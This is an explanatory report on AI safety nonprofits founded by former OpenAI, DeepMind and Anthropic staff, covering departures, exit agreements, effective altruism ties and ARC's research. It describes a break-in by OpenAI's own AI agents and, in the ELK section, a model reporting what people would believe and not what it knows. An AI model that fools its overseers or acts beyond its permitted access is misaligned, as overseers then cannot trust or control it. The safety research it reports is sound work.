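# AI safety nonprofits founded by former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

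## Which organizations count, and what effective altruism is

Since 2021, former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have founded several nonprofits that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. These nonprofits are small compared with the companies their founders left. Some do technical research, while others test AI models for dangerous abilities, forecast how the technology will develop, or draft standards that outsiders might one day use to audit the companies.

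These founders may form a network of their own, or they may be largely the same people as the effective altruists, whose movement paid for much of the early work on AI risk and encouraged its members to take jobs at the labs. The answer affects how much weight to put on agreement among them. Five organizations that reach the same conclusion provide five pieces of evidence if their origins are separate, but fewer, though probably more than one, if their founders read the same books, took the same career advice and applied to the same two funders.

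### Frontier labs and their safety staff

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. Governments and industry apply the word "frontier" to a fairly long list of developers. Britain encouraged "frontier AI organisations" to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks to manage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies, including Naver, Cohere and Meta. The policies describe how a company will test its models for severe risks and address those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. For these founders, the relevant frontier labs are OpenAI, Google DeepMind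 and Anthropic.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all employ people whose main job is to study the harm their models might do. Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Their best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Geoffrey Irving, who helped establish that method early on, recalls in *Why I joined AISI* leading the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

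Other safety staff measure what models can do and try to contain it. Steven Adler led evaluations at OpenAI of dangerous capabilities and of how well AI systems could do useful AI research, according to MATS's *Steven Adler*, a profile from a research training program. Policy staff study what governments, and the company itself, ought to do. Miles Brundage ran two such teams at OpenAI, Policy Research and AGI Readiness, according to MATS's *Miles Brundage (Miles)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

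The boundaries between these jobs are loose, and some of the work brings lab staff into regular contact with outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes their work on whether people can monitor a model through its written reasoning, on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and on the investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents. Korbak was the technical contact for METR in that investigation. Someone in such a job can get to know the staff of outside nonprofits, and earn their trust, long before thinking of starting one. If a separate industry network exists, this is one plausible way for it to form.

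### What a US nonprofit must and must not do

In the United States, a group of this kind is usually a 501(c)(3) organization, named after a paragraph of the federal tax code. Brundage notes in *The Launch of AVERI* that his AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is one.

US law requires a 501(c)(3) to be set up and run for charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes. It has no shareholders. It may pay salaries, even high ones, if they are reasonable for the work, but its earnings may not go to founders or other insiders. If it closes, its assets must go to another exempt purpose or to government. It generally pays no federal income tax on money it earns through its mission, and US donors can deduct their gifts. Most 501(c)(3)s file a public annual return, and the full version shows income, spending and the pay of top staff.

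The rules on politics are stricter. A 501(c)(3) may never support or oppose a candidate for office. It may lobby for or against legislation only as an insubstantial part of its work or, if it opts into a numerical test, up to a sliding cap of at most $1 million a year. Nonpartisan policy research does not count toward that limit. So an institute like AVERI can freely analyze a pending bill on AI audits, but it has to limit what it spends on asking legislators to vote for one.

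The lack of equity is probably the hardest of these terms for a founder trying to hire. Lab employees often hold shares that may be worth a great deal, and a charity cannot offer an equivalent. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that Irving and six others started in 2026, pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but does not try to match the labs' equity, according to its announcement, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

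### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. It draws a good deal on a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more to relieve suffering abroad. It also grew partly out of GiveWell, which two hedge fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded in 2007 to work out which charities achieve the most per dollar. At Oxford in 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The term "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when the Oxford groups needed a name for their umbrella organization.

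Effective altruists took up AI because of how they tend to set priorities, which is by a problem's scale, how few people already work on it, and how much extra effort would help. Human extinction would be an enormous loss, particularly for anyone who also counts the people who would otherwise live in future centuries, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone worked on the chance that AI might cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (where Brundage worked before OpenAI), set out the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An overlapping group in Berkeley, centered on the online forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been making a similar case since the 2000s.

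Many effective altruists never accepted that AI risk should rank above other causes, and they kept giving to malaria prevention. Their main complaint was that the ranking rested on guesses about a technology that did not yet exist. A tiny, invented probability multiplied by an enormous number of future lives could outweigh any charity with measured results. Defenders replied that the probability was not tiny. AI has progressed rapidly since then, which strengthens their reply but does not settle how likely catastrophe is or what a donation can do about it.

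80,000 Hours, a careers service that MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011, turned the argument into job advice. (The name is the rough length of a working life in hours.) It reasoned that if a few companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, their employees' decisions will matter enormously, and one more employee who takes the risks seriously could shift some of those decisions. Even if that fails, the employee gains skills and a reputation that are useful elsewhere. The objection is that a talented hire may speed up the technology, and a respected safety team can make a reckless company look careful. In response, 80,000 Hours steered people mainly toward safety and policy roles and warned that jobs that advance AI capabilities might do harm.

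This advice makes the two networks hard to tell apart. A person who joined a lab because of EA and later left to start a nonprofit is both an industry founder and an effective altruist, and a reader can't tell from "OpenAI" on a résumé which came first. A *prior tie*, meaning a job, grant or public role in an EA organization before the founder joined the lab, is better evidence. A *funding tie*, meaning money for the new nonprofit from a funder rooted in EA, is weaker evidence, since a funder may back people who have no other connection with the movement. What founders call themselves is less useful, because some people who share the movement's ideas have avoided its name since 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud and EA lost one of its largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried.

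Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of two funders that come up repeatedly, and it is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, which was then still purely a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

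The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant process financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its panels have six to twelve recommenders, according to Longterm Wiki's online reference page *OpenAI Foundation*. Each recommender estimates how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, and software uses the estimates to propose how to divide the money. Calling SFF an EA funder is slightly loose, since Tallinn's roots are closer to the Berkeley circle than to Oxford, but it seems fair because the two circles share so many advisers and grantees. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round.

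### The rule and its hard cases

An *industry-origin nonprofit* is a nonprofit whose main purpose is AI safety and that was founded by at least one former employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It can be based in any country.

Counting only nonprofits excludes the most consequential departure, the one that produced Anthropic. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 (Kara, 2026, *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*), with safety as a declared aim. But Anthropic is a company with investors, and it is now a frontier lab itself. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is also a company. Both compete for capital by promising returns, whereas a nonprofit has to persuade donors, who might tie its founder to EA.

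Government institutes are also excluded, since a state sets them up and pays for them. This matters because some founders have also worked at them. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), went on to the US AI Safety Institute and is a senior adviser at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes leaving DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute, starting there in April 2024, and then deciding to leave and found a nonprofit. That nonprofit, Resolution, counts even though Irving worked in government for two years after leaving DeepMind.

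Resolution also shows that an organization can qualify even if most of its founders have little or no background at a frontier lab. Its launch announcement names a founding team of seven, and Irving is the only one whom Resolution introduces with such a background. The others came from the British institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. Any claim about an "industry" network has to allow for founders like these.

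This report does not count a nonprofit just because a former lab employee joined it after it was founded. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, according to the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, but did not found it. The founder must also have worked at the lab before founding the nonprofit. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI fired, was a founding member of the nonprofit Apollo Research in 2023 and joined OpenAI afterwards, so Balesni's time at OpenAI does not qualify Apollo.

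Palisade Research comes closest to qualifying among the organizations excluded here. It is a 501(c)(3), according to its *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, and it studies how AI systems could escape human control. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, helped build Anthropic's information security program, but he explains that he did so through a consulting company, Gordian. A contractor can learn as much about a lab as an employee and form the same friendships, but this report counts only organizations founded by former employees.

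The purpose condition is the most open to argument. AVERI campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading labs, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported at its launch, but Brundage thinks such audits would make sense even if AI were an ordinary technology like electricity. AVERI qualifies on either view, because checking companies' safety and security claims is safety work. Sampura Research, a nonprofit whose founders left Google DeepMind, is harder to classify. It builds "judges", systems of people and AI that assess whether a model's behavior is correct and aligned. It wants its work to favor safety over general capability, but a commenter on its launch post objected that better judges would advance both. The objection has some force, since human feedback training came largely from safety researchers and also helped make chatbots into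 a product. But few technical groups would qualify if side effects on capabilities ruled them out, so this report goes by declared purpose and includes Sampura.

### The roster

| Nonprofit | Founded | Founder from a lab | Former lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2021 | Paul Christiano | OpenAI |
| METR | 2023 | Beth Barnes | OpenAI |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI |
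| AVERI | 2025 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI |
| Sampura Research | 2026 | Rishub Jain | Google DeepMind |
| Resolution | 2026 | Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |

Some of the organizations started before the dates given. METR began in 2022 as a team inside ARC and became independent the following year. AVERI launched publicly only in January 2026, and Resolution launched that June under the name Sequent. Guidelight, a nonprofit that sets standards for AI developers, also belongs on the list. Five of the six founders in the table had worked at OpenAI, and none had worked at Anthropic.

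## Who left the labs, why, and where they went

Most of the founders on the roster had worked at OpenAI, which also had the best-known departures over safety, mainly in 2020–21, 2024 and 2026. Only a few of the people who left founded anything. Most of the others joined a rival lab or an existing nonprofit, or worked alone. Some of them kept acting together through open letters and a court filing.

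### The split of 2020–21

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the announcement that he looked forward to collaborating with the departing group for years.

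Only part of OpenAI's safety team left for Anthropic, though people often describe the split as the safety team walking out. Jacob Hilton (2022), in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, counted seven people on the Reflection team, the main alignment group, at the time of the split. By August 2022 four of them were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. Hilton worked at OpenAI and Altman had reviewed a draft, so the account was not neutral. Howie Lempel, of 80,000 Hours, accepted the count but replied that it ignored seniority. Those who went to Anthropic included Amodei, who had led safety teams before his promotion; his sister Daniela, who had overseen safety and policy; and Chris Olah, who had run the team that studied the inner workings of models.

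Lempel listed thirteen people who made that move, including one consultant. He warned that the list was incomplete and partly based on LinkedIn. He called three of the thirteen effective altruists. He also named three others whom OpenAI had hired since the split: Jan Leike, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo. All three left OpenAI in 2024.

Paul Christiano, who led the alignment team at OpenAI, left at the end of January 2021. He spent a few months planning and doing theoretical research, then announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC). At first he was its only member.

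### The departures of 2024

Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, quit in April 2024. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, resigned in May. They had jointly led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved it after they left. John Schulman, a co-founder, left in August. Miles Brundage left in October, and Ngo and Rosie Campbell had left by the end of the year. Some of that year's departures had no obvious link to safety. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, were among those who left in September, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

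In an interview reported in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left within months, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. He did not publish a list of the people he counted or his criteria for including them. His estimate looks plausible, because Goldman named eleven people who had left, including Kokotajlo, and Kokotajlo's figures imply about fourteen. Hilton's rough count in 2022 had also put about 30 researchers on alignment, though he may have used different criteria. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record in reply but offered no other figure.

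The estimate is weaker evidence of how much safety work OpenAI lost. Kokotajlo said some former members of the superalignment team had moved to other teams, where they could continue similar projects. He was also not counting staff who worked on the safety of current models. He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI also had to decide whether to sign an exit agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms that month in a report that Simon Willison (2024) excerpted on his blog.

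OpenAI enforced this through equity. Its employees' shares (technically "units") vest over time, and employees normally keep their vested shares when they leave. But OpenAI's separation letter told departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of them, and they were often worth millions of dollars. The company offered nothing in exchange for silence except pay that employees had already earned. An employment lawyer whom Vox consulted called the threat "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

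Altman responded within about a day. In a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. He said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that made this harder to believe, including April 2023 incorporation papers for the holding company that handled the equity. Altman had signed these papers, which gave the company very broad power over former employees' shares. He may not have read every clause, but he had approved the arrangement that made the threat possible.

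OpenAI reversed course on May 23, writing to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz noted that OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from earlier promises unless they were mutual. Piper later said that Sutskever's agreement was mutual, and that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the message but could get a release by asking.

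Kokotajlo had already refused to sign, expecting to lose equity he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Few people would do the same, which is probably why the policy worked for as long as it did. The policy would have seriously hindered several of the nonprofits on the roster, since it is hard to audit a company, or publicly forecast what it will do, after promising never to criticize it.

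### The departures of 2026

The 2026 departures involved Anthropic as well as OpenAI and extended beyond safety teams. Jacob Coxon researched pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. He worked at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026, and resigned in September. Coxon wrote in a statement, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that improves itself. He then left the industry, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Others had quit with similar warnings, but Nolan points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing toward catastrophe.

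Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon resigned. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, left around the same time and explained why in a 4,000-word open letter to his former colleagues on December 1. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the culture there "broken", according to an article that month on the trade site Digital Market Reports.

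OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The news broke on October 1, when OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected their separate accounts. Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang, a program manager, said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

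In their joint letter of October 8, the three denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site whose September 1 article had reported worries about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or reducing outside auditors' access. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

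OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders cannot check either version. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break an information rule while doing work that the company would rather not encourage. Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. If current staff believe this, they will probably become more careful around outside groups, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

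### The reasons they gave

Distrust of leadership is the most common reason for leaving in these accounts. When Leike resigned, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo said his own distrust began before November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then quickly rehired him, and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. He told Goldman that there was no turning back after that. He also described the breaking of a plan that, as he understood it, the companies had in 2022. They would test for long-term risks, commit voluntarily to responses if models crossed dangerous thresholds, and let governments use these tests and commitments as a template for regulation. By August 2024 OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, a California bill to put safety requirements on the most powerful models.

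In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (roughly, "Why are top AI researchers defecting from their own companies?"), the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) discussed interviews that *New York Magazine* had just published with eight former employees of the three labs. The article concluded that they had known about the risks all along, and that some had joined because of them, but that they had since lost trust in the companies and the people running them. This fits Kokotajlo well but Coxon less so. Coxon recalled that the job had at first felt much like any other mathematical research. He became frightened later, by the prospect of the next models and of research that no longer needed people to direct it.

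Limits on publishing come up less often, but they matter here because a nonprofit can remove them. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage was much warmer about the company. He called his post advising its executives and board essentially his dream job, but he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. Some of the eight interviewees had a similar practical reason. They thought research on unemployment and social change would go better outside a company.

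Others among the eight objected to military work, according to 不懂经. Only this reason has little to do with effective altruism's usual argument about AI, because someone can object to a defense contract without believing that AI might escape human control.

These are the reasons people gave in public, and most had more than one. Ngo said his concerns about OpenAI were only part of why he left, and that he had really enjoyed his time there. People who leave for family reasons or better pay seldom explain why in an open letter.

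### Letters and a court brief

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI dropped its exit terms, thirteen current and former lab employees took the first large joint action by publishing an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism of risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

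In August, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both signed, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to take part in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their request with an amicus brief, a document in which someone who is not a party to a case offers information to the court (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, 2025). The twelve argued that OpenAI's plan to turn its nonprofit-controlled business into a more conventional for-profit company would betray the mission for which they had joined. One of them, Todor Markov, tied the brief to the exit agreements. He accused Altman of lying to staff about his own role in them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say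 Sam Altman misled them*.

The judge refused the brief, saying it contained factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. Within two weeks of filing it, several signers had also backed "Not For Private Gain", an open letter opposing the same restructuring. Fortune named Steven Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger among those who signed both. The letter was aimed mainly at the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. That October, OpenAI completed a restructuring that left its nonprofit in control, after the two offices had reviewed the plan for a year, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The letter may have helped, but the two offices heard many other objections.

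Four people signed both the "Right to Warn" letter and the brief: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. This is fairly good evidence of a network that formed at work. The signers shared a former employer and knew its promises and exit papers firsthand, and most of their demands would make sense to someone who had never heard of effective altruism. But it was a network of OpenAI alumni more than of the whole industry, and it existed mainly to make OpenAI keep its promises. Signing a letter together also takes much less commitment than running an organization together.

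### How often leaving leads to founding

The brief's twelve signers are a convenient sample because they all used their names. Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* lists them. The table shows what they were doing in 2025, around the time of the filing.

| Work in 2025 | Number | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Founder of a nonprofit | 1 | Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) |
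| Staff of a nonprofit founded by others | 3 | Hilton (ARC), Campbell (Eleos AI), Neil Chowdhury (Transluce) |
| Employee of another lab | 1 | Markov (Anthropic) |
| Independent | 2 | Adler, Ngo |
| Not classified | 5 | Krueger, Girish Sastry, Saunders, Wainwright, Jeffrey Wu |

So at least one in twelve had founded a nonprofit. The number could be higher if any of the five unclassified signers had also founded one, and it could still grow, since people sometimes found an organization years after leaving, as Geoffrey Irving did with Resolution.

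The earlier departures give similar rates. In 2020–21 Christiano started a nonprofit, while the thirteen people on Lempel's list went to a company. Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate implies about fourteen departures, of which only his own is on the roster. Adding Brundage, who left two months after the estimate, makes it two in fifteen. These samples are tiny and overlap (Kokotajlo, Markov and Wu appear in both the brief and Goldman's article), so their agreement is weak evidence. Probably around one in ten of the safety and policy staff who left OpenAI founded a nonprofit. The rate for lab employees in general must be far lower.

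Selection could bias the estimate in either direction. The twelve cared enough about nonprofit control to accuse a powerful former employer in court over it, so they may have been unusually drawn to nonprofit work. But of the five people on the roster who had worked at OpenAI, only Kokotajlo signed, so the sample misses most of the known founders. Someone who runs a nonprofit that needs a lab's cooperation, or who works for a government, has good reason to stay out of a lawsuit against that lab. Everyone in the sample came from OpenAI, which had an unusually public quarrel with its former staff, so the result may not apply to Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

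The three who joined existing nonprofits are perhaps more typical. Benton also joined one in 2026. Now that organizations like ARC and METR exist, a researcher who wants to work outside the labs doesn't have to start a new one.

### Whether to leave or stay

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, asked safety-minded lab employees to quit on October 8, 2026, the day the three fired researchers published their letter. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he asked employees to consider whether they were doing the same. He argued mainly that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that the United States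 must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that it must get there first because only it would use the technology morally.

Zarkesh made a similar argument about Anthropic in particular, which Faisal (2026) summarizes in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. Zarkesh argued that Anthropic thinks it must lead in capabilities because no other lab would take the right precautions, and that this belief speeds up the race and makes cooperation between labs harder.

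Bengio granted that there are real reasons to stay at the labs, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has a stake in whether people leave, because he was openly recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work, so he could offer people who left a place to work.

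Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to Anthropic, to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains his decision and makes the fullest case for working inside a lab. Carlsmith was at least as worried about the danger as Bengio. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

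Carlsmith argued that frontier labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it, and supporting regulation. He tentatively judged that the good Anthropic does in these ways outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race. But he did not rest his decision on that judgment, because he thought one person's work could do good even inside a company that does harm overall. To those who preferred to focus on slowing AI down, he replied that a slowdown mainly gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, and that someone has to do that work.

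He conceded that Anthropic may be absorbing too much of the field's talent, that he was adding to the problem, and that colleagues and equity can influence a person's views. He had negotiated that Anthropic would approve what he wrote about his work there, and that he could write about other subjects, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he found he could not write as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

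Bengio and Carlsmith agree about the size of the danger but disagree mainly about what happens after a worried employee leaves. If the company hires someone less worried, it becomes a little less careful and barely slows down. If the employee is hard to replace, or if many leave at once, the race might slow and the public might take notice. The effect probably varies by job. Bengio's advice seems stronger for people like Coxon, whose research made models more capable, than for people whose safety work depends on access that only a lab can give.

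The value of leaving a lab also depends on whether outside organizations can see enough to be useful. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubted that governments would find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening at the frontier. He went to METR to help give outsiders that view. But METR also needs people inside the companies. If every safety-minded researcher had left OpenAI before METR investigated the agents' break-in, there might have been no one willing to do Korbak's job properly.

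## The Alignment Research Center and METR

ARC and METR began as one organization. Paul Christiano announced ARC in April 2021 as a theoretical research organization, and Beth Barnes later built a team there to test AI models for dangerous abilities. That team became METR, which is now several times larger than ARC. Jacob Hilton and Joe Benton joined the two organizations after leaving their labs.

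### Christiano's ties to effective altruism

Christiano was active in effective altruism years before he worked at a lab. In March 2014, while a computer science graduate student at Berkeley, he was a research adviser to 80,000 Hours and a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Stafforini's interview *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*. The 80,000 Hours role alone would count as a prior tie to effective altruism.

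In the interview he disagreed with much of what the movement was doing. He thought donors would learn so much over the next decade that his best choice of charity might then do several times as much good. He therefore wanted money to go into comparing causes and had little interest in expanding global health programs that already worked. He also rejected estimates that money spent on growing the movement earned returns of more than 30 percent a year.

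Christiano's closest tie was to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed, when explaining its $30 million grant to OpenAI, that OpenAI researchers Christiano and Dario Amodei were also its technical advisers and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had discussed the grant with its technical advisers and relied largely on their views in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind best fit what it wanted in a partner. It did not name the advisers it consulted, so it is unclear whether Christiano helped assess the grant to his own employer.

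Christiano kept these ties after he left OpenAI. In December 2021 he was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Filan, 2021). A profile on the EA Forum, written after he founded ARC, lists him as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a board member of Ought, another AI nonprofit. He is married to Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking and now works at METR.

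### Why he left OpenAI

Christiano left OpenAI mainly because he wanted to do more theoretical work, he explained in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session he held three months later. He had always expected to return to theory and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it. He said he would probably have left sooner, but he was managing the alignment team after Geoffrey Irving left.

Christiano also left partly because many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had gone to Anthropic, which made staying less useful. The safety teams were being reorganized, so it seemed a good moment to hand his team to someone else, though he admitted that this might be a rationalization. He described no falling-out with OpenAI's leaders. The team continued under Jan Leike, and Christiano still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment research. His departure therefore had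 little in common with those of Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024.

A theorist also gives up less by leaving. Someone who studies the behavior of the newest models needs access to them, but Christiano planned to work mostly with mathematics and thought experiments. The research was also risky, so a company with products to ship would have reason to put its researchers on something surer. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should align powerful AI at about 50 percent, and said that people around him thought it much less likely.

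Christiano hoped the labs would adopt ARC's techniques, and ARC was not meant to compete with them. When asked how his research might do harm, he said, among other things, that it might give cover to irresponsible projects that wanted to look as if they were contributing to alignment, or bring dangerous AI sooner if developers needed alignment techniques to make powerful systems useful. He thought it much more likely that the work would not matter.

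### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's first major project was "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). The online explainer *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?* describes ELK as the search for a way to make an AI system honestly report what it knows. ARC's first technical report, published in December 2021, used the example of a diamond in a vault.

An AI system runs the vault's security. It can predict what the cameras will show if it takes a given series of actions, and the owners approve a plan if the diamond is still visible at the end of the predicted video. Suppose that under one plan, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one. The predicted video still appears to show the diamond, so the owners approve the plan. But to predict that video correctly, the AI probably had to work out what the thief would do, so the information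 that the diamond is gone is somewhere in its internal calculations.

The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The owners train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly in that training:

- One translates what the AI knows into plain language. In the photograph case it answers no.
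- The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that. In the photograph case it answers yes.

The people were right in every training case, so both reporters gave the same answers. More examples of the same kind would not distinguish the reporters, because they give different answers only in cases that people cannot label correctly. The second reporter might even be easier to learn, since predicting human beliefs could be simpler than translating the AI's own representation of the world.

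ARC proposed a training strategy, then tried to invent a situation, however unlikely, in which the strategy would produce the wrong reporter. If ARC could describe one, it revised or dropped the strategy. Every strategy in the report failed at least one of these tests.

The problem also applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano had helped develop at OpenAI. If a model can fool people, training can reward it for answers that match what they already believe.

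### ARC's current research

ARC has since moved from eliciting a model's knowledge to calculating its behavior from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In its posts, ARC has described this as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should.

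Hilton led ARC for much of this period. He has a PhD in set theory from the University of Leeds and worked at OpenAI on human feedback, interpretability and scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. He was ARC's executive director while Christiano was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST, the institute's parent agency. Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director and that Hilton was staying as vice president of research.

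One line of work concerns behavior too rare to show up in testing. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, a tester would need about a million runs to expect to see it once, and about a hundred million to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10 percent. A popular model might be used that many times in a day. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described experiments in which methods that used a model's internal workings beat simple repeated sampling.

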